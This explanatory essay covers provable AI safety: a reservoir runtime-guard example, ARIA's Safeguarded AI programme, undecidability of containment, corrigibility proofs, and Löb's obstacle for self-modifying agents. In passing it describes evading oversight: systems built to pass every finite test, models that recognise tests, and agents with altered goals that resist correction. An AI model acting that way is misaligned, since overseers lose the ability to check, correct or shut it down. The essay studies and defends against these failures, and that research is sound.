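A small example shows how the three components fit together. A reservoir holds at most 100 units of water, and a neural network controls its pumps and gates. Once an hour, the network proposes a change *u* between −5 and +5, where a negative number means releasing water. Rain or leakage then changes the level by a further amount *d*, which is never more than 2 in either direction. If the level is *x* now, the level an hour later is

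*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *d*.

This equation and the limits on *u* and *d* make up the world model. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. Nobody trusts the network, because it may be badly trained or an attacker may have tampered with it.

The engineers place a runtime guard between the network and the gates. A runtime guard is a simple, verified part that blocks or replaces an unverified part's outputs while the system runs. This one allows a change *u* at level *x* only if

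*x* + *u* + 2 ≤ 100,

and otherwise substitutes −5, the largest possible release. At level 90, it allows every proposal, because even +5 gives 90 + 5 + 2 = 97. At level 96, it allows +2, which gives exactly 100, but it rejects +5, which gives 103. The guard then releases 5 units, and the level an hour later lies between 89 and 93.

The proof that the reservoir never overflows is an induction over time. Suppose that the level *x* is at most 100 at the start of some hour. A release of 5 satisfies the guard's condition, because *x* − 5 + 2 = *x* − 3, which is at most 97. A permitted action therefore always exists, and whatever the network proposes, the change that reaches the gates satisfies *x* + *u* + 2 ≤ 100. Rain adds at most 2, so

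*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *d* ≤ *x* + *u* + 2 ≤ 100.

The next hour also starts at 100 or below. If the first hour does, every later hour does too.

This argument works only if there is always a permitted action. Suppose rain could add 6 units in an hour. At level 100, even the largest release might leave the reservoir at 101. A cleverer guard wouldn't help, because in a long enough storm the level would rise by at least 1 every hour even with the gates fully open. The engineers would need bigger gates. With the existing ones, they can guarantee safety only if rain never adds more than 5 units in an hour.

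The guard sometimes blocks a harmless action. If the level is 96, the network proposes +5 and the reservoir then leaks 2 units, the level would only have reached 99. The guard blocks the action anyway because it has to allow for the worst case before the weather is known. This restriction is modest in this example, since the network can still aim for any level up to 98.

A network that proposes −5 every hour will empty the reservoir without breaking the specification. If the town needs at least 20 units, the engineers can add the condition *x* + *u* − 2 ≥ 20. The permitted changes then run from 22 − *x* to 98 − *x*, and the network can make at least one of them at every level from 20 to 100, such as adding 2 at level 20 or releasing 2 at level 100. But releasing 5 is no longer always an acceptable substitute, since at level 21 it would take the reservoir below 20. The guard would have to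 substitute the nearest permitted change. Each time the engineers add a requirement, they must check again that an acceptable action exists in every situation, and requirements may conflict as they accumulate.

### What the reservoir proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof is everything it takes for granted. For the first version of the guard, it includes the following:

- The reservoir can really hold 100 units, and starts with no more than that.
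- The gauge gives the true level.
- The pumps and gates make exactly the change that the guard sends them.
- Rain and leakage never change the level by more than 2 in an hour.
- Overflow can happen only at the hourly readings. If 2 units of rain fall on a full reservoir before the gates have released anything, it overflows in the middle of the hour.
- The guard's code, its compiler and its hardware work correctly.
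- Every command to the pumps and gates goes through the guard, and neither the network nor anyone else can alter the guard or the gauge.

Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions if they accept a trade-off. If the gauge may be wrong by 1 unit, replacing the 2 in the guard's condition with a 3 restores the proof. The true level is at most 1 above the reading, so the extra unit covers the error. The largest release still always passes, because the reading can't exceed 101 and 101 − 5 + 3 is 99. But the network has one unit less to work with.

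Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for when the world model might be wrong. If the chance of this is at most *ε* in each step, the specification holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Suppose that the rain has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit in any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the formula guarantees only about a 42% chance of a year without overflow. The real chance may be much higher, since a downpour does no harm when the reservoir is half empty. To guarantee 99%, the engineers would need a limit that the rain exceeds less than about once in 870,000 hours. A proof that is certain within its model can therefore give quite weak assurance about the real reservoir if the model is only fairly reliable.

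For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose software that checks during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a backup controller if they don't. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and has fewer safety requirements to meet. The reservoir's engineers could likewise compare each new level with the one their equation predicts. A discrepancy of more than 2 would mean that the rain, the gauge or the gates had departed from the model. But the engineers would find out only afterwards, perhaps when the water was already over the top, so they would also need some spare capacity.

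Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that anyone can read this list of assumptions and dispute it. They argue that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Critics reply that nobody can write an adequate model or specification for most of what people want from AI.

### Why Rice's theorem does not stand in the way

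Like the filter of Melo and colleagues, the guard avoids Rice's theorem by checking each proposal as it comes. The engineers don't need to know whether the network would make an unguarded reservoir overflow. In their proof, the network is only the source of a number *u*, which the guard uses once an hour in two additions and a comparison.

Within the world model, every controller behind this guard keeps the level at or below 100, so no difficult cases remain to sort. The network doesn't have to halt, because if no proposal arrives in time, the guard can release 5 units, which it must be able to do anyway. In this respect the guard requires less than the filter, which waits for the model's output.

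The proof does not answer the hard questions about the network, such as whether it will ever propose something the guard has to block, or whether it manages water well.

Guaranteed safe AI also includes proofs about the network itself, for instance that a particular trained controller keeps a system stable without a guard. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about individual networks, but for large networks they may be very hard to find. Developers can make such proofs easier to find by training a network with verification in mind. The original plan for the largest public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice included this kind of training.

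### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research in the United Kingdom, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in February 2024. The later revision, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that society should use powerful AI in critical settings only behind a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI system that models the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits.

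Existing frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, would do much of the work of building an AI that is safe by construction. They would help experts write a world model and a specification, and teams of people would audit both. They would search for proofs that an AI controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit, and produce certificates for a formally verified checker. Finally, a training process would adapt a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

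Dalrymple divided the programme into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would build languages and tools, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, would train a controller with proved safety limits that outperformed uncertified ones, to answer the claim that such controllers could not compete. The third would put a system to work in a real organisation, to answer the claim that nobody would use one. Possible settings included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

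The plan also included a theory of how technical success would change the behaviour of companies and governments. Dalrymple thought that they would agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if this required less than 15 years of research and the benefits along the way exceeded 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple estimated that the prevailing expectation was 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%. Those figures came from a simplified game-theoretic model, not a survey, but they show how much the plan depended on people being willing to wait.

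### The turn to tooling and cybersecurity

ARIA planned to fund the whole machine-learning strand through a single £18 million grant to one organisation, with applications due on 1 October 2025, but it never awarded the grant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November, gives the reasons. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had already thought that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. Close to the deadline, a colleague suggested stopping the process at once, and Dalrymple and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

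The strand therefore ended before anyone had tried to train the controller it was about, so its cancellation is not evidence that a certified controller is impossible or uncompetitive. Dalrymple's reasoning was about who would develop the necessary abilities, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. But the early end also means the programme has not refuted the objection that the strand was meant to answer.

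ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems, though projects already under way continued. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview page, gives a reason more directly related to the original plan. ARIA had worked on the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both beneficial and harmful uses might not become openly available, which it now considers false. This matters because a gatekeeper protects only the systems that people put behind it. The guard on the reservoir works whatever the network proposes, but it doesn't protect a second reservoir whose owner connects the same network directly to the gates.

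Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, became director. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann describes two changes since the original. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The second change is a setback for the original theory, in which the technical work was supposed to bring about that agreement. But it reflects a judgement about politics, and a gatekeeper could still work in a country or company that chose to use one.

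Cybersecurity now comes first among the applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals published on 20 May, explains why it suits proof. An attack over a network consists of sending bits to a machine, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker can do. If they specify how the software may behave and prove that it always behaves that way, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. This applies Tegmark and Omohundro's argument to a part of the world that is unusually easy to model. Such a proof doesn't cover attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with the software supply chain. ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

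ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a model of the attacker may leave out real methods of attack, so it planned to pay a separate team to attack the verified software. The projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the attackers and one to review the results. Testing is still useful in a programme about proof, because a successful attack on verified software would reveal a mistake in the trusted base.

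ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also opened the call to further applications, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that the programme moved to cybersecurity because it needed to have an effect sooner and because results come back much faster in information technology. These reasons differ from the one a reader might infer, that modelling the physical world proved too hard. At the time, the leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet what they once sent over dedicated wires.

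The change alters what the proofs are about. Dalrymple originally wanted proofs about an AI system acting in the world, such as a network that balances a grid. Most of the new work concerns ordinary software that AI helps to write and verify. A firewall can be verified without a model of electricity demand, so a verified firewall would support the claim that AI can produce useful proofs at scale, but it wouldn't show whether anyone can model a grid well enough to certify its controller. ARIA still funds research on that question, and its *Funded projects* lists active teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates, including one at Oxford that aims to certify AI agents in the world. Another team, from the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

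## The case that generality brings the limits back

The network that runs the reservoir does one job, and its guard takes only a number from it. Companies hope to build AI systems that would do almost any job a person can. These systems would write and run programs, and perhaps rewrite themselves. Critics of the construction-first approach argue that such a system can't stay inside a provably safe class of programs, because being general partly means being able to leave any such class.

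### An AI that can run any program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm anyone. The paper proves that no procedure can do this in every case. The proof is the earlier one about the safe, with "harm humans" in place of "open the safe".

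That proof is about arbitrary programs, whereas a developer is concerned with one AI. To apply the proof to a single AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. This assumption strengthens the argument. For example, an AI that runs whatever code a user types in is a single fixed program, and its developers may understand every line of it. But no algorithm can determine which inputs will lead it to do harm, because the inputs include all programs.

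Alfonseca and colleagues also reject restricting the machine to a limited class of programs and inputs. They write that formal verification suits applications such as train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in this way.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disputed the assumption a month later in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They argue that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. They point out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose, and a machine could have them too. The researchers add that an AI's consequences may still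 be very hard to predict in practice.

CSER is right about the logic, but the restriction it proposes would now prevent a lot of useful work, because coding agents spend much of their time running programs that users, strangers or the agents themselves have written. Limiting what those programs can affect would prevent less of it. A web browser runs code from every site its user visits, and nobody works out beforehand what the code will do. The browser runs it in a sandbox, which gives it no instruction for reading the user's files. Sandboxes have bugs, but building one doesn't require solving the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues prove the impossibility of exact containment, which blocks an action if and only if it is harmful. Their proof doesn't rule out sandboxes, which block many harmless actions too.

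Leaving out harmful operations works less well when no particular operation does the harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI's language contains an explicit operation that harms humans, which a defender could leave out. But an AI that talks to people might do harm by persuading someone of something, using the same operations that it uses to give good advice. A sandbox can't distinguish the two, so the developer again needs a judge function. The range of things an AI can affect is therefore a more serious obstacle than the range of programs it can run.

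Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a more technical objection, that Rice's theorem covers only inputs and outputs, while containment may also depend on how a machine works. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where someone could read it, then erase it and give the same outputs as a machine that never held the secret. Fox infers that it remains open whether containment is decidable. This offers developers little hope, because Turing's 1936 theorem, on whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, already applies to what a machine writes along the way. No check for this kind of leak can be right about every program, because a program can run an arbitrary program first and write the secret in memory only if that program finishes.

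Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much larger conclusion from undecidability. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they argue that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general agents, and recommend a mixture of agents with different goals that keep one another in check. But undecidability doesn't rule out that a particular general agent is aligned, or even that someone could prove it. Their experiments measured how readily language models changed their opinions in ten debates on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments in all. The results bear on the proposed remedy but don't test whether misalignment is inevitable.

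### What the trilemma rules out

Melo and colleagues argued that an AI restricted to finite, halting machines becomes checkable in principle. In a direct reply, Gumbau Mezquita grants this for any single finite configuration, but argues that an AI that changes itself needs a guarantee that covers every configuration, because any of them could come next. The obstacle is Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can decide which ones are. A single configuration can also be too large to check. The best move in any chess position is decidable because chess has finitely many positions, but there are about 10^44 of them, too many for any computer to search.

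Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results. No verifier for highly expressive systems that improve themselves can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. A sound and complete verifier gives the right answer every time. No algorithm can do that across all finite configurations. An algorithm can do it for one fixed configuration, but the worst cases are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe, without a proof, that some of those problems take impractically long to solve.

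A verifier can still have two of the three properties:

| Property given up | What the verifier still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Gives a quick verdict and approves every good system, along with some bad ones | A set of tests |
| Completeness | Gives a quick verdict and never approves a bad system, but turns away some good ones | The kit for averages; the reservoir's guard |
| Tractability | Gives the right verdict on every system, eventually | Trying every input of a fixed length |

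The construction-first approach is compatible with the trilemma because it deliberately gives up completeness. It is also compatible with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that in any given system of rules, some true statements that cover every size have no proof. Useful ones may still have proofs. For example, the induction for the averaging kit covers systems with any number of parts, and the reservoir proof covers any number of hours, without anyone checking each size separately.

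Gumbau Mezquita's reply therefore works against Melo and colleagues' claim that halting makes alignment decidable, which was already the weakest part of their case. It doesn't address their proposal to build systems from proved parts.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Self-modification raises a harder problem, because a proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule, a procedure that takes the current version's code and always returns the next version's code. For a large class of these rules, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the update would change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

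The proof applies Rice's theorem to whether a program keeps its status when it is updated. The update rules treat programs with the same behaviour alike, so whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it does. Some programs keep their status and others don't, so keeping it is a non-trivial semantic property and therefore undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and counts such a system as narrow rather than general.

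This conclusion goes further than the theorem, as in Gumbau Mezquita's own example. There, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input. The update rule produces a next version that gives the same answer as the current one on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. The theorem applies, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether its status will change. But suppose the developers already know that the current version finishes on every input. The next version won't, because it runs forever on input 1. An algorithm that always answers "no longer safe" is then right every time, because the only difficulty was determining whether the current version was safe.

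Other update rules do support the conclusion. Suppose the current version stores a program T but never runs it, and the rule produces a next version that runs T and then opens the safe. The current version is harmless, but the next one opens the safe if and only if T halts, which no algorithm can determine for every T. So if developers allow unrestricted updates, they can know that the current version is safe and still have no general way to tell whether the next one will be.

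But developers don't have to allow unrestricted updates. The theorem assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If developers have proved that their rule never does this, the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that allowing only a small, fixed set of changes can avoid the result, though it limits the system's capacity for self-improvement.

A system built from the averaging kit can keep changing forever and stay certified. It starts as the model that returns the brightness *a*, and at each step it replaces itself with the average of itself and *b*. For a picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the successive versions output 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No two versions compute the same function, yet every output of every version lies between 0 and 1. This system is not general, but the network behind the reservoir's guard has far more freedom. It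 could rewrite itself into an entirely different program every hour as long as the guard stayed the same, because the proof doesn't depend on what the network is.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers using a second AI to supervise the first, but argues that a weaker supervisor will miss some violations, while an equally expressive one will need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor must foresee everything the AI could do and that it also modifies itself. A proof checker does neither, and it stays small and fixed no matter how capable the system that produces the proofs.

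If an updated version of an AI system starts work before its check finishes, it runs without a certificate in the meantime. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the new one passes, but a developer racing competitors may not want to wait.

### A changing system that passes every test

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that, at each stage, check a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve the system if all the behaviour they check is correct. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that it approves at every stage, even though each system violates the property.

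Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the tests at stage *t* cover inputs 0 to *t*. Let version *t* of the system answer those inputs correctly and all larger ones wrongly. Version 100 passes all 101 of its tests but fails on input 101. The next round of tests includes 101, but version 101 answers it correctly and fails on 102. Every version passes all its tests while answering infinitely many inputs wrongly.

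Gumbau Mezquita treats this as a limit on every verifier that finishes, because such a verifier can examine only a finite amount of behaviour. But the theorem covers only verifiers that judge solely by observed behaviour. It therefore limits testing, but not proofs about code, such as the one for the clip. The limit on testing deserves some weight, since models that can recognise a test make the evasive sequence less artificial than it looks.

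### Agents that an attacker has altered

A developer can choose to use only proved parts, but an attacker who takes over the system can use unproved ones. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies this problem for corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and pursue its task. The weights ensure that no available task reward can outweigh disobedience or a lie. Any agents it creates inherit the same goals. Nayebi proves that an agent that optimises these goals is corrigible and that, if it has learned them slightly wrong, the probability of a violation has an upper bound that depends on the size of the errors.

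None of this applies once an attacker has overwritten the agent's goals. Nayebi shows, by another reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine for every altered agent and every environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Restricting which agents people may run would help, but Nayebi thinks people would be unlikely to accept this. The alternative is to ask only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps. That question is decidable, because a checker can in principle follow every possible run for that many steps.

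Nayebi also argues that such checks can be fast and can keep the agent's weights and its users' data private. The claim about speed needs some caution. If an agent tossed forty coins and misbehaved only when all of them came up heads, a chance of about one in a trillion, a checker that sampled a million runs would almost certainly miss it. Nayebi also has in mind runs as long as present-day safety tests, a few thousand tokens, which an agent that works for hours would soon exceed.

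Defenders may find it easier to check whether anyone has altered an agent than to determine whether an altered agent is safe, and the first check can make the second unnecessary. Because the first check concerns only the agent's form, a computer can do it by comparing the agent's code and weights with an approved copy. The comparison protects only computers that the defenders control, so it does nothing about a stolen copy running elsewhere.

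Großmann makes the broadest claim of this kind, that alignment is not solvable even when someone has specified precisely what the system should do. Besides the hardness results for neural networks, Großmann cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable. Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day.

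That last point is a reason to want proofs wherever people can get them. Großmann uses the phrase "by construction" for building aligned systems through training methods such as learning from human feedback. These methods start from examples rather than proved parts, so their failures are not evidence against the approach of Melo and colleagues. Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The remaining claim is about guarantees for open-ended use. The worst-case theorems give good reason to doubt such guarantees, but they do not settle the matter for any particular system.

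### Successors that arrive with proofs

A fixed list of permitted changes is rigid, and an AI that keeps to one may miss most of the ways it could improve. A more flexible rule would allow any change that comes with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to demand proof-carrying code before they run a program, and developers could apply the same demand to an AI's own updates. The procedure would have four steps:

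1. The AI writes a new version of itself.
2. It searches for a proof that the new version meets the specification.
3. A small checker, which the AI can't change, examines the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the new version replaces the old one.

If the first version is safe and every later one has passed the checker, then all of them are safe, however many there are. But the AI has to give up every safe update for which it can't find a proof.

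A sound checker never passes a bad update, so it isn't open to Gumbau Mezquita's objection that this kind of repeated certification has no general guarantee of correctness. But the search in step 2 isn't guaranteed to succeed. The AI may reach a point where it can't prove any further improvement safe, and then it stays as it is.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The machine rewrites its code when it has proved that making a change now will serve the goal better than continuing to search for alternatives. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof-searching program. Each proof shows that a change serves the goal, so it ensures safety only if the goal includes safety and the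 axioms are true.

Letting a system change its proof machinery creates a new difficulty. Suppose the next version will also install later versions whenever it finds suitable proofs. To show that the next version is safe, the current one has to show that everything its successor will ever accept is safe, which means proving in its own logic that whatever this logic proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this impossible.

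### Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

□A means "the system's logic proves A". To trust its proofs of A in the relevant sense, the system must prove □A → A, meaning that if there is a proof of A, then A is true. If the system's logic is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then by Löb's theorem it can prove □A → A only if it also proves A. This holds even though □A → A seems harmless, since a proof is supposed to guarantee that its conclusion is true.

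Let A be "deleting the backups is safe", and suppose that the system trusts its proofs of A. A standard technique for self-reference, which Kurt Gödel introduced, produces a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the logic proves L, then deleting the backups is safe". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → A. The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose the logic proves L. Then it also proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L.
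2. It also proves □L, because confirming that a proof is valid is a mechanical calculation, and the logic can reproduce it.
3. Together these give a proof of A. So if the logic proves L, it proves A, or □L → □A.
4. The system trusts its proofs of A, so □A → A. Combined with step 3, this gives □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
6. Since it has proved L, it can prove □L, as in step 2. Step 4 then gives A.

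The system has proved that deleting the backups is safe without using any fact about backups. The same derivation works for every other statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of A are trustworthy only if it can already prove A. A version of the theorem also holds for systems with limited memory and time, so being finite doesn't exempt a real machine.

People outside the system are in a better position. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider an AI that says whether programs always finish, and that may answer "don't know". They call it safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. Now take a program that asks the AI about the program itself. If the answer is "always finishes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it returns 0. A safe AI can't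 give the answer "always finishes", because that would make the answer false. So the program returns 0, provided that the AI always responds. (Panigrahy and Sharan give a more elaborate program for an AI that might not.)

Anyone who trusts the AI can prove in a few steps that this program always finishes, but the AI can never say so. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a safe and trusted system can't be an AGI, which they define strictly as a system that can solve every problem for which people have a provably correct solution. Failing on one contrived program would matter little in practice. The example is more useful for showing that people can rely on the AI's safety as a premise in cases where the AI can't. If the AI reasoned from "this AI is never wrong" here, it would answer and be wrong.

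Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named the resulting problem for self-modifying agents the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent is one that will approve the construction of agents very like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose such an agent acts only when it has proved an action safe, and wants to build a faster successor with the same logic and the same rule. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also prove, even for actions it has never considered, that if an action can be proved safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to do all its successor's thinking in advance, which removes most of the reason for building a successor.

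The agent could give its successor a slightly weaker logic that its own logic can prove correct. But the successor must give the next agent an even weaker logic. Suppose the first agent has 100 extra axioms in a stack, each stating that the logic made up of everything below it is correct. Each generation loses the top axiom, so the hundredth successor has none left and can't approve another agent in this way.

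### Ways round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two restrictions that remove the difficulty. One forbids the second agent to act, so it only proves theorems for the first. The other limits which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite.

Both rely on the difference between having a proof and trusting proofs in general. If an assistant supplies a proof that some action is safe, the first agent can check the proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself, without needing to know that the assistant is reliable in general. The fixed checker in the four-step procedure has the same advantage. People show once, from outside, that the arrangement is safe, taking the soundness of the checker's logic as a premise that the AI never has to prove.

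The checker doesn't have to stay the same. People could permit a replacement whenever the existing checker has approved a proof that the new one accepts only statements the original logic can prove. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the claim is about what a program accepts, not about what is true. If the original logic is sound, every later checker will be sound too. An AI could get a much faster checker this way, but not one with a stronger logic.

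Other work tries to let agents approve their successors without a fixed outside authority. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a result that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic, convenient properties. It shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are such an environment. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. Löb's derivation needs a system that can combine what it has proved, confirm that it has proved it, and reason about its own ability to do so. Standard theories of knowledge and belief make similar assumptions, and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two modified logics that avoid the contradiction and, it argues, are still defensible descriptions of human-like knowledge and belief.

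Another option is to give up certainty, since Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this to ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. They first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in an environment where results depend only on outward behaviour, and prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself whose choices it can't predict.

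For an agent that makes its choices one at a time, the simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues also requires that these choices never undermine one another. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with assumptions that are easier to defend. They present all their results as mathematical sketches. Even a finished theorem of this type would leave a gap, because an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to remove a safeguard may be indifferent to removing it. A fixed checker doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, but it needs hardware and software that keep the agent from altering it.

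## The case that proof only moves the problem into its assumptions

A fixed checker can confirm every step of a proof, but not that the reservoir's gauge works. Some engineers think AI's worst dangers lie in assumptions like this one, which a proof can't check, so they expect little from safety proofs even where Rice's and Löb's theorems allow them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to verify an AI relative to a world model and a specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test software against stated properties. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objected that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

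Andrew Dickson makes the same case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), where the first challenge is that "Mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world". One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to programming faults, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of the risk.

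Both critics are responding to very large promises. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Their three main objections are that nobody has an adequate model of people, living bodies or whole societies, that nobody can measure the physical facts a proof relies on well enough or keep them true, and that nobody can write a specification for "no serious harm".

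### A valid proof and an overflowing reservoir

The reservoir's guard allows a change *u* at level *x* if *x* + *u* + 2 ≤ 100, because in the world model, at most 2 units of rain fall an hour. Suppose the level is 99 and the network proposes −1. The guard allows this, since 99 − 1 + 2 = 100. Then 4 units of rain fall, and the level reaches 102. The proof is still correct, because it established only that the reservoir won't overflow if the rain stays within 2 units an hour. Supporters of formal methods accept this limit. One of them writes in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) that proofs give assurance that code matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

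Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, replied to both critics. Part of her answer is to overestimate hazards on purpose. If the engineers assume that up to 4 units of rain can fall, the guard requires *x* + *u* + 4 ≤ 100. At level 99, the gates must then release at least 3 units, and the same storm leaves the reservoir exactly full. However, the network can no longer aim for any level above 96. The engineers also can't increase the margin indefinitely, because the gates release at most 5 units an hour.

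Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It may be vague, but it must include everything that can really happen. This answers the complaint that no model is exact, since the proof doesn't need an exact one. But the engineers must still find out whether 4 is enough, and that depends on the weather.

### Models of people and living bodies

In the bioterrorism scenario of Tegmark and Omohundro, a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety. Dickson takes this to require predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. The cell was made of two billion atoms, and simulating it was close to the limit of the science at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating one for a year would take around a billion billion times as much work, even if its cells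 were as simple. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro, replying to Dickson, pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has energy

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

where *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from rest. The energy stays constant and the first term is never negative, so ½*kx*² can't exceed E, and *x* can't exceed √(2E/*k*). If E is 4 and *k* is 2, the weight never moves more than 2 units from rest, however long it swings. Nobody has to work out where it will be at any particular moment. One reader of the exchange doubted that any such simplification exists for complex minds built from neural networks, and the exchange produced none.

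Ammann suggests a comparable shortcut for viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a modeller could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any could let the virus in. The model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across, instead of a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. This answers the claim that a whole-body simulation is necessary, provided that someone can calculate the interactions without missing a dangerous one. But it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which wouldn't need a virus's proteins to get in.

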